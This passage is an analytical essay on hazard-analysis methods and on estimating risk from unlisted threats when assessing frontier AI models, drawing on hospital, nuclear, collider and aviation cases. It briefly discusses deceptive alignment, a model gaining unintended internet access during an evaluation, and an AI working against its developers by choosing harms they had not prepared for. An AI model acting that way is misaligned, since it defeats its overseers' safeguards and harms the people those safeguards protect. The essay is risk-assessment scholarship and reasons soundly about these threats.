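The analysts then ask why the agent might stop the unit too soon. It might misunderstand the situation. For example, if the sensors detect only a dozen common gases and the new material gives off something else, the agent might conclude that the air is clean. Its way of choosing commands might also be flawed. If the company has told it to make as many samples as possible, it might cut the cleaning short to start the next one. The manager might have told it to save electricity at night. When an analysis covers security, the handbook adds the possibility that an outsider has tampered with the agent's instructions. The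 agent might also give the right command to a unit whose filter is already full.

An engineer can derive a rule from each cause. For the false picture, the rule could be that the agent cannot stop the unit until the furnace is cold, whatever the sensors read. The engineer can write this rule without knowing which materials the agent will try or which gas the furnace will produce. It would therefore protect people from some gases that nobody has described, as long as the filter can capture them.

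The case is harder if the danger lies in what the laboratory learns. Suppose the agent also sends finished recipes to clients. The hazard is now that a client receives a recipe nobody has reviewed, and the unsafe command is to send it too early. STPA would lead the company to hold each recipe until a person has reviewed it. That is a good place to stop a dangerous recipe, but the analysis would not show the reviewer what to look for, and the reviewer might well approve a recipe that made a new class of weapon possible.

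### Proposals to use these methods on AI

Several researchers want AI developers to adopt methods of this sort, and Ziosi and colleagues describe two of the proposals. Koessler and Schuett (2023) consider the fishbone method useful where uncertainty is high. Analysts draw a possible harm as the head of a fish and its possible causes as the bones, so they work backwards from the harm to its causes, as in STPA. Koessler and Schuett warn that the method is poorly suited to complex causes such as competition between companies. They also recommend using published catalogues of AI risks so that analysts overlook fewer of them, but warn that a catalogue can make people think they have covered everything.

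Wisakanto and colleagues (2025) adapt probabilistic risk assessment, which nuclear engineers use to break an accident into steps and estimate the chance of each. To find risks, their analysts go through aspects of the AI system, including its abilities, its knowledge of particular fields and what its surroundings let it do, and trace how each might lead to harm. This is fairly close to HAZOP, except that the analysts examine aspects of a model instead of pipes.

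Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, objects to the term "threat modeling" because it implies an attacker, and some AI risks have none. Chin treats dangerous abilities as hazards and suggests STPA for risks in which small events reinforce one another. But Chin's worked examples start from six risks that people already discuss, such as cyberattacks and loss of control, and trace the steps from hazard to harm. Feakins and colleagues also demonstrate their approach on threats taken from earlier work on AI safety, namely weapons and deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims. They concede that it is currently unclear which hazardous events a developer should identify. Neither paper therefore demonstrates a search that starts without named threats.

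Feakins and colleagues are more convincing about when to search. They criticise the safety cases that AI researchers have begun to sketch, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. In their view, the researchers mostly wait until a model is finished and then argue that it is safe because tests found nothing dangerous. Aircraft makers also test their aircraft, but they base their case on decisions made throughout the design to make a crash less likely, rather than on the absence of crashes during testing.

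AI developers make comparable decisions when they choose what to leave out of the training data and whether to adopt a design that performs better but makes the model's reasoning harder to read. A search for hazards at that stage can still change the model. It can also lead to safeguards that don't depend on a particular threat. Readable reasoning, for example, would help a developer notice many kinds of trouble, including some that no one has listed.

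### How much the searches miss

Some of the best evidence on how well these searches work comes from hospitals, where researchers have run them side by side. *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (Potts, Anderson and colleagues, 2014) studied a London service in which pharmacists look after patients taking warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. The researchers held two workshops on the same day, with the same facilitators and the same diagram of the service's work. Five staff attended each, matched by profession and new to these methods. One group used SWIFT, a quick method in which participants ask "what if" questions about each step, much as they would use guide words in HAZOP. The other used a healthcare version of failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), listing the possible failures at each step and scoring how likely and how serious they were.

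The SWIFT group found 61 risks in two hours, and the FMEA group found 72 in six hours. Their lists had little in common. Of the 61 SWIFT risks, 17 had a full match on the FMEA list and 11 had a partial one. The FMEA group gave its highest rating to 12 risks that it wanted to pursue, and none of these had a full match on the SWIFT list.

Potts and colleagues used the overlap to estimate the total number of risks, with a method biologists use to count wild animals. If a second round of trapping catches 37% of the animals marked in the first, it has probably caught about 37% of the whole population. The FMEA group found about 37% of the SWIFT group's risks, counting each partial match as half, so its own 72 were probably about 37% of a total of roughly 190. The two groups together found about 110, which leaves some 80 that neither found. The estimate may be too low, because it assumes that a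 risk found in one workshop is no more likely to turn up in the other, when in practice some risks are much more obvious than others.

Earlier investigations of the same service had identified poor communication with other parts of the health service, especially family doctors, as a key problem, but both workshops largely missed it. The diagram covered only work under the service's own control, while the most serious risks arose when patients passed from one service to another. The FMEA group asked whether patients understood their treatment, but dropped the question because it didn't fit the procedure. Neither group mentioned hygiene or needle safety, although the clinics take blood.

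Some of the disagreement may have come from the people rather than the methods. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, studied two teams that each used FMEA to analyse how staff prescribe, give and monitor the same two antibiotics. The teams worked at two hospitals in one English health trust. According to Potts and colleagues, the teams described the process in similar ways but identified few of the same risks, and they disagreed about how severe the shared ones were.

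Shebl and colleagues then compared the teams' lists with 22 incidents that staff had reported over three years. Thirteen were of kinds the teams had listed. Of the other nine, two involved a chart that gave the wrong route for the drug, and seven were missed doses, the failure that staff reported most often. It is odd that two teams of professionals overlooked missed doses. HAZOP's guide word NO or the first of STPA's four questions would have prompted them to consider these immediately, so a different method might have done better, although the SWIFT group had similar prompts and still missed a lot.

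The teams were better at finding failures than at estimating their frequency and severity. Their scores for how often a failure would happen had little relation to how often staff reported it. They mostly rated severity between five and seven, on scales that usually run to ten, while the matching reports described no harm or minor harm. The teams may have been imagining the worst outcome. FMEA ranks failures by multiplying their scores for severity, probability and ease of detection. Shebl and colleagues consider this mathematically invalid, because a score of eight means worse than a score of four, but not necessarily twice as bad.

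Defenders of STPA can argue that it is a better method than either of these. Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison with older methods, including HAZOP, STPA found all the scenarios that the others found and many more. In some comparisons, the system had already had a real accident that the analysts didn't know about, and only STPA found its cause. This is a good way to test a search for unnamed dangers, because the findings can be checked against a known cause that the analysts weren't told. But Leveson and Thomas are STPA's leading advocates and give no figures, and a method could do better than HAZOP and still miss a great deal.

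Potts and colleagues advise using several methods together and checking them against reports of past incidents. In cancer radiotherapy, however, 49 of the 62 studies covered by *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* used a single method.

AI developers could borrow the comparison as well as the methods. A company that believes its list of threats is nearly complete could have two teams draw up lists separately and see how far they agree. If the lists differ as much as the ones in London did, the belief is wrong. Close agreement would be weaker evidence, since both teams might share the same blind spots, and the comparison would miss any danger that neither team could have conceived of. It would still be an easy way to test a claim that developers now mostly take for granted.

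### What changes with a general-purpose model

A hospital clinic is far easier to describe than a frontier model. HAZOP needs a full description of the system and a clear idea of what each part is for. STPA can start from a less detailed description, but it still needs a system boundary and a list of losses to prevent.

Losses are the easiest of these to carry over to AI, because the endless ways people can come to harm lead to only a few kinds of harm. Analysts can still miss one. For example, OpenAI's definition of severe harm doesn't cover a manipulated election.

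Intended function is much harder to define. The pipe in the refinery has a correct rate of flow, but a general-purpose model has nothing comparable. Ziosi and colleagues point out that developers have to consider unintended uses as well as intended ones, and that methods for anticipating misuse are immature, partly because what a model can do depends on how people prompt it and which tools they connect to it. Better methods may not solve a further problem. HAZOP looks for departures from the design intention, and there is none when a model explains chemistry to someone planning an attack, because it is doing what its designers wanted it to do for a student.

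STPA doesn't need a departure, but it does need specific hazards. Leveson and Thomas warn analysts not to write "the aircraft experiences unsafe flight", because the analysis has to explain what "unsafe" means. "The model gives dangerous help" has the same fault, and the obvious fix is to specify which help is dangerous, but that requires naming a threat. The laboratory avoided this difficulty by treating all furnace gas as suspect, which took some electricity and a few filters. An AI company can't treat every answer as suspect without making its model nearly useless. It can do so only for rare and consequential acts, such as sending out a new recipe.

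The analyst must also decide where the system ends. According to Ziosi and colleagues, frontier AI blurs the roles that risk standards rely on, because one company may build a model, another may train it further, and a third may put it into a product. The usual advice in STPA is to draw the boundary around whatever the designers have some control over. That is sensible for an aircraft, but for an AI model it would leave out the user, who may be the source of the harm. The warfarin clinic drew its diagram this way and missed its worst risks. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the analyst has almost no commands from the developer left to analyse.

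A partial answer is to analyse particular uses of a model and leave the model in general to other methods, such as red-teaming, in which testers try to make it misbehave. The laboratory agent has a job, a building and a manager, so an engineer can draw a diagram of its setting. An engineer can also diagram the computers on which a company tests its own models. A HAZOP team would have gone through the connections to those computers and asked what would happen if a model had MORE access than it should. That question is directly relevant to the evaluation in which Anthropic's models had unintended access to the internet. The question is routine and requires no theory of what the model might do online, although its relevance is easier to see in hindsight.

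Developers could do more now to analyse particular uses of their models. Ziosi and colleagues find that many companies' safety policies cover what a model can do and how it tends to behave more systematically than what it is connected to and where people use it. But analysing particular uses doesn't settle whether to release a model, because a company releases one model for thousands of uses and can't describe most of them beforehand. Ziosi and colleagues also note that many harms emerge only after other firms have built the model into their products.

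AI developers also lack good records to check their searches against. Hospital staff had reported missed doses for years, so Shebl and colleagues could show that the two teams had overlooked them. Many databases of AI incidents depend on voluntary reports, so they may over-represent incidents that attracted publicity rather than those that were most likely or most serious, and no database can include a kind of event that has never happened.

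### Which unspecified threats a search can reach

These methods work best on the mildest kind of unspecified threat, a new route to harm in a field already on the list. If someone can draw the system, the methods find routes that nobody had written down, and the analysts don't need much inspiration. They can sometimes also find a threat from an unlisted field, if it passes through the drawn system and ends in one of the listed losses. For example, the laboratory's analysts might have been thinking only about theft when the four questions led them to the exhaust.

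A search without a list of threats would still miss most harms that nobody has conceived of, and a hypothetical example shows where it would fail. Suppose a HAZOP team had met in 1930 to examine a store of radium, and had applied the guide word MORE to the rate at which radium gives off energy. That would have produced the premise of Wells's novel. The team would then have looked for a cause, and the physicists present would have known of nothing that could make radium decay so fast. The NSW Department of Planning tells teams to reject a deviation if its causes are too unlikely to be meaningful, so the team would have rejected this one.

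The guide word would have led the team to the right question, but the team would have dismissed it based on what they knew about physics. Teams have to dismiss some possibilities this way, or every study would fill up with impossible accidents. The guidelines allow teams to minute only their key findings, which saves clerical work in an ordinary refinery. In a search for threats that nobody has specified, teams should also record what they rejected and why. If a team in 1930 had written "no known way to speed up the decay", later physicists would have known when to reopen the question.

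## The case for including unlisted threats in the risk estimate

However well a company searches for hazards, it will probably miss some, and it still has to decide whether to release its model. Several researchers argue that its estimate of the total risk should include the threats it missed, even though it can't describe them. A builder does something similar by adding 10% to a quote for unforeseen costs. The builder doesn't know whether the problem will be rotten joists or a late delivery, but expects something to go wrong and knows from earlier jobs roughly how much it will cost. AI developers have no comparable record, so much of the dispute is about whether they can produce a meaningful figure.

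### Listing risks and adding them up

In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025), Collman, Rogero and Brewer address the argument to AI companies. The essay reviews the safety policies that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had in place by March 2025.

They judge a policy by how well it manages the threats people already understand, improves that understanding, and accounts for the threats nobody yet understands. They compare this to crossing a minefield, which requires avoiding the mines you can detect, getting better at detecting mines, and not stepping on the ones you can't detect yet. They think most of the companies try to avoid known threats and a few do research that improves detection, but almost nothing in the companies' policies deals with undetected threats. They consider OpenAI's old process for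 finding unknown unknowns inadequate because it would have listed a danger only after somebody noticed it and offered no protection until then.

Collman and colleagues want developers to estimate the total risk of what they are doing, including threats they haven't identified, say how much risk they would accept, and stop if the estimate is higher. Similarly, someone who can't detect the individual mines in a field can still estimate how many there are and decide whether to cross. They criticize companies for identifying risks one at a time and never estimating the total. To show that a developer can put a figure on the unknown part, they suggest it could write that it sees a 5% chance of catastrophe through pathways it hasn't anticipated. They think even a guess to the nearest factor of ten would help, because a 20% chance of disaster calls for a very different response from a 0.2% chance.

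Unlisted threats can add up to a substantial risk even if each one is small. In its March 2025 policy, Anthropic committed to making a compelling case that no threat model it had left out represented a substantial amount of risk. Collman and colleagues point out that this covers each missing threat separately but not their combined risk. Suppose a model could cause a catastrophe in 200 unlisted ways, each with an independent chance of one in 10,000. No single one would look substantial, but the chance that at least one of them happened would be about 2%.

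They also object to how Anthropic treats persuasion in the same policy. Anthropic acknowledged that highly persuasive models might be dangerous but left them out of its commitments because the ability was not well enough understood. In their view, a developer can leave out a danger if it has good reason to put the risk below some stated level. Poor understanding is not such a reason, and if anything should raise the estimate.

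Collman and colleagues think that anyone who built a superintelligence with today's understanding would most likely cause a disaster, and they suspect that companies avoid publishing a total risk estimate because an honest one would be unacceptably high. But a reader who thinks the risk is tiny has just as much reason to want the estimate published so that others can check it.

### When the safety argument itself may be wrong

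*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) explains how to allow for errors in a safety argument. Suppose a report concludes that an activity has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a catastrophe. That figure is right only if the report's argument is sound, and the argument may contain a mistake.

Call the catastrophe X, and let A mean that the argument is sound. The catastrophe can happen either when the argument is sound or when it isn't. The chance that the argument is sound and the catastrophe happens anyway is P(X | A) × P(A), where P(X | A) is the probability of X given A. The chance that the argument is unsound and the catastrophe happens is P(X | not A) × P(not A). These cases cannot overlap and cover everything, so the total is their sum:

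P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The report gives only P(X | A), the probability of a catastrophe if its argument is sound, which is one in a billion. Ord and colleagues suppose that the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed and that, if it is flawed, the chance of a catastrophe is one in a thousand. The total probability is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. If the catastrophe did happen, the likely explanation would be a flaw in the report's argument.

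For an AI model, A can be the claim that the developer's list leaves out no important threat. Suppose the developer puts the risk at 0.1% if the list is complete, is 95% confident that it is, and thinks the risk would be 2% if it weren't. Then:

P(X) = 0.1% × 0.95 + 2% × 0.05 = 0.095% + 0.1% = 0.195%

Including unlisted threats doubles the risk estimate from about 0.1% to about 0.2%, even though the developer was 95% sure its list was complete. The unlisted threats matter this much only because the listed risk is small. If the listed threats had carried a 10% risk, the same unlisted threats would have raised the total to only about 10.1%. The correction therefore makes the most difference to developers who say their models are very safe.

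Ord and colleagues argue that doubt about the argument behind an extremely low risk estimate is more likely to raise the estimate than lower it, because almost any other value is higher. The effect of omissions from a list of threats is simpler, since a missing threat can only add to the total, although the developer may also have overestimated the listed threats, and correcting that would lower it.

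Flawed arguments are fairly common. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers would be retracted if all of them received the scrutiny given to papers in top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They divide the possible flaws into errors of calculation, modelling and theory. A missing threat could be an error of modelling or of theory. In the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test, the designers understood the physics but left one reaction out of their model, and a bomb they expected to yield 4 to 8 megatons yielded 15. Lord Kelvin made an error of theory when he calculated from the Earth's heat loss that it was 20 to 40 million years old. He could not have allowed for the heat from radioactive decay because nobody knew that radioactivity existed. An AI developer might likewise overlook a familiar threat, or miss one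 that depends on something nobody has discovered yet.

Their main case is particle colliders, which some people feared might destroy the Earth. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in New York State, physicists put the chance that it would do so by creating a dangerous form of matter at less than two in a billion per year. Their argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of containing an error, the argument had a 0.3% chance of being flawed, far larger than the risk it was meant to measure. It did turn out to have a flaw. It relied partly on the fact that cosmic rays had been causing similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Earth, the Moon or the visible stars. In 2005, five years after the collider opened, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that anyone able to consider the question must be living on a planet that survived.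 After correcting for this, they put the risk below one in a trillion per year, lower than the original estimate. So a flaw in a safety argument is a reason to trust its figure less, but it doesn't show that the activity is dangerous.

Some physicists still quote probabilities too low for any argument to support. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote a safety analysis of the larger collider at CERN, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. A mistake in the reasoning is so much more likely than this that the figure is almost useless as a guide to the actual risk.

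Independent arguments for the same conclusion reduce doubt about it, though never to zero. Ord and colleagues praise the CERN analysis for combining several such arguments. The first is that any black holes the collider made would evaporate. If they didn't, they would probably carry an electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have made similar ones that got stuck in the Earth. If that were also wrong, the survival of dense stars shows that the black holes would grow too slowly to matter. An AI developer could likewise add to its list of threats an argument that doesn't depend on the list, such as that the new model is no stronger than one the public has used for a year without trouble.

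### A probability for "none of the above"

The probabilities of rival possibilities have to add up to 100%, so an analyst who divides all of it among the possibilities she can name leaves no room for any others. Philosophers deal with this by adding a catch-all hypothesis, which is true if none of the named ones is.

Many of them think that nobody can sensibly give the catch-all a probability. *The Nature of Awareness Growth* (de Canson, 2024) collects their arguments and rejects them. Wesley Salmon, for example, spoke of the catch-all's "utter intractability". A physicist in the 1890s could compare two theories by how well each fitted the evidence, but couldn't judge how well the evidence fitted a theory nobody had yet proposed. Salmon therefore advised scientists to compare the theories they had and leave the catch-all out.

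Salmon's advice works for some purposes. A developer can judge that a biological attack is twice as likely as a catastrophic cyberattack without any view about unlisted threats, and that comparison may be all it needs to divide its testing budget. But the total risk includes unlisted threats, so a developer that follows the advice can't also claim that the total is low.

de Canson replies that people can have evidence about a possibility without knowing what it contains. Imagine that someone gives you a wrapped book, and the only kinds of book you can think of are novels and poetry. If you know that the giver loves experimental literature, you have good reason to think the book is something else. Similarly, a physicist who knows how many past theories have failed has reason to expect that today's will too, without being able to say what will replace them. de Canson adds that plenty of possibilities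 are hard to judge even when people understand them perfectly well, so the catch-all isn't a special case.

This argument seems right. An assessor who has watched the field add new dangers to its lists every few years has some evidence that more will come. But you know your friend's tastes, and the physicist can learn from centuries of failed theories, whereas nobody has much experience with models more capable than any before them. The argument shows that a catch-all category can have a well-founded probability, but it doesn't settle whether the one for unlisted AI threats does.

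The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed that people who learn of a new possibility should keep the ratios between their existing probabilities the same, a rule called Reverse Bayesianism. Suppose an analyst thinks that the next AI catastrophe has a two-thirds chance of being biological and a one-third chance of being a cyberattack. A colleague then describes a third kind, and the analyst gives it 10%. Under the rule, she would lower the other two to 60% and 30%, keeping a biological catastrophe twice as likely as a cyberattack.

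In their 2021 philosophy book *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson show that this rule can fail. Suppose you see your partner, who claimed to be working late, going into your best friend's house. You conclude that they are having an affair and aren't just friends. Then someone suggests that they might be planning your surprise party, which hadn't occurred to you. An affair should now seem less likely relative to friendship, so the ratio between the two probabilities should change. A newly described AI threat could do the same if, for example, it gave an innocent explanation for behaviour that had looked like sabotage. Even where the rule works, it doesn't tell the analyst how much probability to give the new threat, or how much she should have reserved for unlisted threats before her colleague described it.

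When someone expects to have missed something, Steele and Stefánsson add a column headed "??" to the usual table of choices and outcomes. The column covers only the further possibilities that she suspects she has left out. They doubt that anyone can make sense of a column for everything else that might be true.

The main example is a plan to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, which nobody has tried on the scale needed. A policymaker could favour the plan under every outcome she can name and still reasonably reject it. Suppose she thinks there is a 90% chance of one of the named outcomes, worth 10 points on average, and a 10% chance of something else, which she values at −200 points. The plan's expected value is then 9 − 20 = −11 points, so she should turn it down. Once she has given the unnamed outcomes a probability and a value, she can calculate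 expected value in the usual way.

Steele and Stefánsson also defend a principle they call Awareness Reflection, which gives some help in estimating the risk from unlisted threats. Under this principle, if you expect that thinking of more possibilities will change your probability for something, and you trust your better-informed future judgement, you should change it now. Suppose a developer's estimate of total risk has gone up each time it added a threat to its list. If it expects to add more threats and raise the estimate again, its present estimate is too low by its own standards. The developer can see this without knowing what the next threat will be.

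### Toby Ord's one in thirty

The best-known figure for unlisted threats comes from Toby Ord, who co-developed the flawed-argument formula. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, he puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from unforeseen human-made risks in the next hundred years at about one in 30. An existential catastrophe means human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's potential. His estimate for engineered pandemics is the same, and his total for all existential risks is one in six, about five times as high.

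Ord's estimate of one in 30 is a judgement rather than a calculation, and he says it could easily be three times too high or too low. In support, he argues that if scientists had listed the coming century's existential risks in 1930, they would have missed most of the ones in his book. He also sees no sign that people are discovering or creating new risks more slowly.

The 1930 example is good evidence that such lists are incomplete, but much weaker evidence of how likely the missing dangers are to end in catastrophe. In the more than 95 years since, none of the dangers that those scientists would have missed has destroyed humanity. That is only mildly reassuring because, as Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out, nobody would be here to discuss it if one had. Ord's figure covers every technology over a whole century, so a developer can't use it for the release of a single model.

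### Writing scenarios and pricing them

Carpenter and colleagues propose a procedure, which they call dark speculation, that produces estimates instead of a single judgement. A public or private agency writes a detailed story of a catastrophe that has never happened and sends it to a group of underwriters, people who price risks for insurers. The underwriters estimate how likely the event is over a given period and how much damage it would do. The agency combines their answers with estimates for catastrophes that have already happened, publishes the result, and writes another story.

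They borrow their model of losses from insurance. Catastrophes arrive at random at some average rate, and each causes a loss of random size. If N catastrophes have happened by time t, and Z₁, Z₂ and so on are the losses from each, the total loss is:

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N

The average yearly loss is the average number of catastrophes per year multiplied by the average loss from each. For example, a catastrophe that happens once in 200 years and costs $50 billion adds $250 million a year. The underwriters must supply these two numbers for each story.

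Their example of how this might work comes from the US government's terrorism insurance programme, which required insurers to estimate what they would pay for damaged property, interrupted business and injured workers after a hypothetical car bombing in Atlanta. The bomb would go off at a named street corner at 11 a.m. on 19 September 2023, with 100 pounds of TNT and 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium. A light wind would carry the caesium about ten kilometres north-east.

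The detail lets an insurer look up which buildings it covers in the affected streets, which a general question about radiological terrorism would not. But the government mainly asked for losses and didn't need the insurers to estimate how likely the attack was, which is the harder question for AI. People had also been discussing radioactive car bombs for years. Similarly, Carpenter and colleagues' example for AI, in which a terrorist uses a model to design a nerve agent and releases it on the New York subway, belongs to a domain that several developers already list.

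The proposal calls for the writers and the underwriters to be separate people. Someone who invents a frightening story may find it too convincing, while a separate underwriter can judge it nearly impossible. This could correct for alarm as well as complacency. But it works only if the underwriters are good at judging such stories, and an underwriter who prices storms or car bombs has no particular expertise in what an AI model might do next year.

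Carpenter and colleagues also prove that an analyst who skips the procedure will underestimate the risk compared with one who follows it. For example, if the imagined catastrophes would cost an average of $1 billion a year, and an unaided analyst thinks of only a quarter of that risk, her estimate is $750 million too low. The result follows almost directly from the assumption that the underwriters' errors in pricing losses average out to zero, which nobody can check because none of the imagined catastrophes has happened.

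In the model, total risk is the sum of the risks from observed, imagined and unimagined events, but the published estimate covers only the first two. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge this, and warn that people who have been through the procedure may become overconfident and underestimate the risk from unimagined events. They also note that the choice of stories may be biased towards events that are too dramatic, not dramatic enough, or similar to what the writers already know. They recommend varied teams to reduce these blind spots.

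If an AI working against its developers knew which harms they had imagined and prepared for, it might choose one they hadn't. The risk from unimagined harms could then grow even as scenario writers identified more of them. Carpenter and colleagues therefore suggest keeping some scenarios secret, and accept that this would make it harder for experts to share what they know.

Using written scenarios therefore means accepting much of the argument that an assessment needs a named threat. The underwriters can't price a threat until the writers have named it, and from then on it is an ordinary threat with an unusually detailed description. The procedure adds a way to keep naming new threats and to assign them probabilities. Threats that nobody has imagined still need a catch-all, and Carpenter and colleagues offer no number for it.

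### How much of the number is temperament

Critics can say that a number for the catch-all mostly measures its author's anxiety. Karni and Vierø themselves come close to this view. According to Steele and Stefánsson, they interpret the value someone places on the catch-all as how much that person generally likes being surprised. A developer who enjoys surprises would then see little risk in an unprecedented model, and a nervous regulator would see a lot, even if they had the same information.

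The table shows how much room there is for this by applying the formula to the developer with a listed risk of 0.1% and varying the two numbers the developer had to guess.

| Confidence that the list is complete | Total risk if an incomplete list means a 0.2% chance of catastrophe | Total risk if it means 2% | Total risk if it means 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.30% |
| 95% | 0.11% | 0.20% | 1.1% |
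| 80% | 0.12% | 0.48% | 4.1% |

The totals differ by a factor of about 40, even though all of them are based on the same tests and the same list of threats. A company that wanted to release its model could choose a total from the top left of the table, while Collman and colleagues would presumably choose one from the bottom right or beyond it.

However, some of these guesses are less arbitrary than others. A developer can collect evidence about whether its list of threats is complete by comparing lists from separate teams, as in the London clinic, or by counting how often it has had to add a threat. The chance of catastrophe if the list is incomplete is much harder to estimate. Ord and colleagues call the equivalent number for colliders the hardest part of their formula to estimate and admit that people have very little idea what it should be. Test data or the record of similar natural events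 can sometimes put a limit on the chance of catastrophe.

Steele and Stefánsson argue that more than a taste for surprise is involved. Their policymaker can expect the unknown effects of spraying particles to be bad because the unforeseen effects of major technologies have often been bad. She can state this reason and others can dispute it, perhaps by pointing to unforeseen effects that were good. It supports raising the risk estimate more than it supports any particular figure. Someone who accepts it could still put the unlisted risk from a new model at 0.02% or at 2%.

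*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an article on how public bodies should treat warnings of disaster, defends rough figures on practical grounds. It compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers warned against the 1986 launch without evidence from large statistical trials. Risk managers often have to use disputed probabilities based on expert judgement, and they cannot avoid this when doing nothing is one of the options. This is a fair reply to anyone who wants to wait for better numbers before deciding. It helps less in choosing between the cells of the table, because the *Challenger* engineers were worried about a particular part, the rubber seals in the booster rockets, and had seen it damaged on earlier flights.

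Another worry is that a catch-all could be used to forbid anything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't somehow destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that nobody can prove that *not* dropping it won't do so either. With no plausible mechanism on either side, the two possibilities cancel out. They needn't cancel for a powerful AI model, because a system that can do unprecedented things could plausibly cause unprecedented harm. It could also plausibly bring unprecedented benefits, such as a cure for a disease that nobody expected it to help with. A developer or critic who counts either unlisted risks or unlisted benefits when judging a release should therefore count both.

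### Leaving the number out

Collman and colleagues have a stronger reply to the charge of guesswork, which is that companies are already guessing. When a developer adds up the listed risks and weighs the sum against the benefits, it treats the unlisted risk as zero. That estimate is harder to defend than most alternatives, because it is justified only if the developer is certain that nothing important is missing from its list, and few developers would claim that.

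The reply doesn't apply to every developer who declines to give a figure. A developer could call the listed total a minimum and say that the risk is at least 0.1%, which is honest and requires no guess about unlisted threats. But a minimum can only justify holding a model back. A developer that had promised to release nothing with a risk above 0.15% would still need some reason to think that the unlisted threats added less than 0.05%.

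## The case that the gap cannot be closed

Putting a number on unlisted threats doesn't reveal what they are, and many people think nobody could finish the list. Some argue that nobody can prove a list complete just by examining it, others that testers rely on theories that may be wrong, and others that a model more inventive than its assessors may find routes to harm they couldn't have imagined.

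### A list of reactor accidents

In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, a pioneering attempt to calculate the risk of accidents at American nuclear power plants. The analysts drew event trees, which start from a mishap such as a broken pipe and branch according to whether each safety system works, and fault trees, which trace a failure back to its possible causes. From an enormous number of possible accident sequences, they picked the few that seemed to add most to the chance of a reactor core melting.

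Critics doubted that they had found all the important ones, and in 1977 the Commission set up a seven-member panel, chaired by the physicist Harold Lewis, to review the study. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, accepted that it is "conceptually impossible to be complete in a mathematical sense" when drawing such trees. An analyst can check only the branches she has thought of.

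The panel thought it superficial to object that every analysis is incomplete by definition, since nobody claims to cover every possible accident. It cared whether analysts could show "with reasonable assurance that only small contributions are omitted", and it considered an omission significant only if it would at least double the overall risk.

The members disagreed about whether the study met this standard. In the three years since it came out, nobody had found a new accident sequence that would double or triple the estimated risk. Reactors also had several hundred reactor-years of relevant experience, perhaps enough for the first signs of a major overlooked accident to appear, but none had, except possibly a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. Some members concluded that the missing sequences might multiply the estimate by a small factor at most, and certainly not by ten. Others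 had "a nagging uncertainty that something will turn up". One member, Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could ever give much confidence about a system as complex as a nuclear plant.

Six months later, in March 1979, a reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The accident was a small loss of coolant made worse by human error. The 1975 study had identified both as important sources of risk, and the panel had complained that regulators were paying them too little attention. The sociologist Charles Perrow made the accident his main example of one that nobody could have predicted, because several trivial faults had coincided. Nobody could have listed that combination in advance, but a list can be useful without describing the exact route an accident will take, provided that somebody acts on it.

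AI developers could give the same kind of answer as the panel, by saying how large an omission would have to be to matter and then arguing that theirs are smaller. But their evidence would be weaker. The reactor analysts were mostly concerned with one event, a core melt, so an overlooked sequence might still have shown up as a melt or a near miss. The harms from AI have no single event like this to count.

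### Tests that share a mistake

Testers can't reproduce the whole world, so they have to choose which conditions matter based on what they already believe. *Anatomy of a Disaster* (Downer, 2010) uses the term "epistemic accident" for an accident that happens because engineers held a well-founded but false belief about a technology.

Downer's main example is an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 that lost 18 feet of its roof at 24,000 feet above Hawaii on 28 April 1988. A flight attendant was swept out and died, but the pilots landed the plane. Boeing's engineers had known that the fuselage skin might crack, so they had divided it into ten-inch panels bounded by metal straps. A crack would turn when it reached a strap, and the skin would flap open and release the air safely. They expected the largest ruptures to come from broken engine blades, so they drove two 15-inch blades into a pressurised section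 of fuselage, and the skin flapped open as planned. They also pressurised and depressurised half a fuselage 150,000 times, to represent twice the aircraft's intended life, and found no major cracks.

The fuselage of Aloha's aircraft broke open after 89,680 flights. The aircraft was nearly 20 years old and flew in warm, salty air. The glue between the overlapping sheets of its skin hadn't bonded properly, so water got in and corroded the metal. The rivets then carried loads meant for the glue, and tiny cracks formed around many of them. These suddenly joined into one crack too long for the straps to stop. The test fuselage had been new, properly glued and dry. The engineers had measured its wear by the number of pressurisations because they believed pressurisation was what wore a fuselage out.

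The accident was partly foreseeable, however. The NTSB, which investigates US air accidents, concluded in *Aloha Airlines, Flight 243, Boeing 737-200, N73711* that the probable cause was the failure of the airline's maintenance programme to find the damage. *Aloha Airlines Flight 243, N73711*, by the US aviation regulator, the FAA, lists many earlier warnings. Reports of corrosion in these joints went back to 1970. In 1987 the FAA ordered airlines to inspect two of them, although Boeing had recommended inspecting others too, including the one that failed. Boeing had also warned Aloha that its most heavily used 737s were deteriorating. A passenger noticed a crack as she boarded, but didn't tell the crew until after the accident.

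The false theory still did harm, because it led engineers to leave the thin fuselage skin out of a special inspection programme for older aircraft. They assumed that the skin would flap open and make any serious damage obvious, and the FAA notes that several tests and the aircraft's service record had seemed to confirm this. An AI developer could make the same mistake by assuming that a dangerous ability will first appear in a milder form, and using that assumption to justify testing less.

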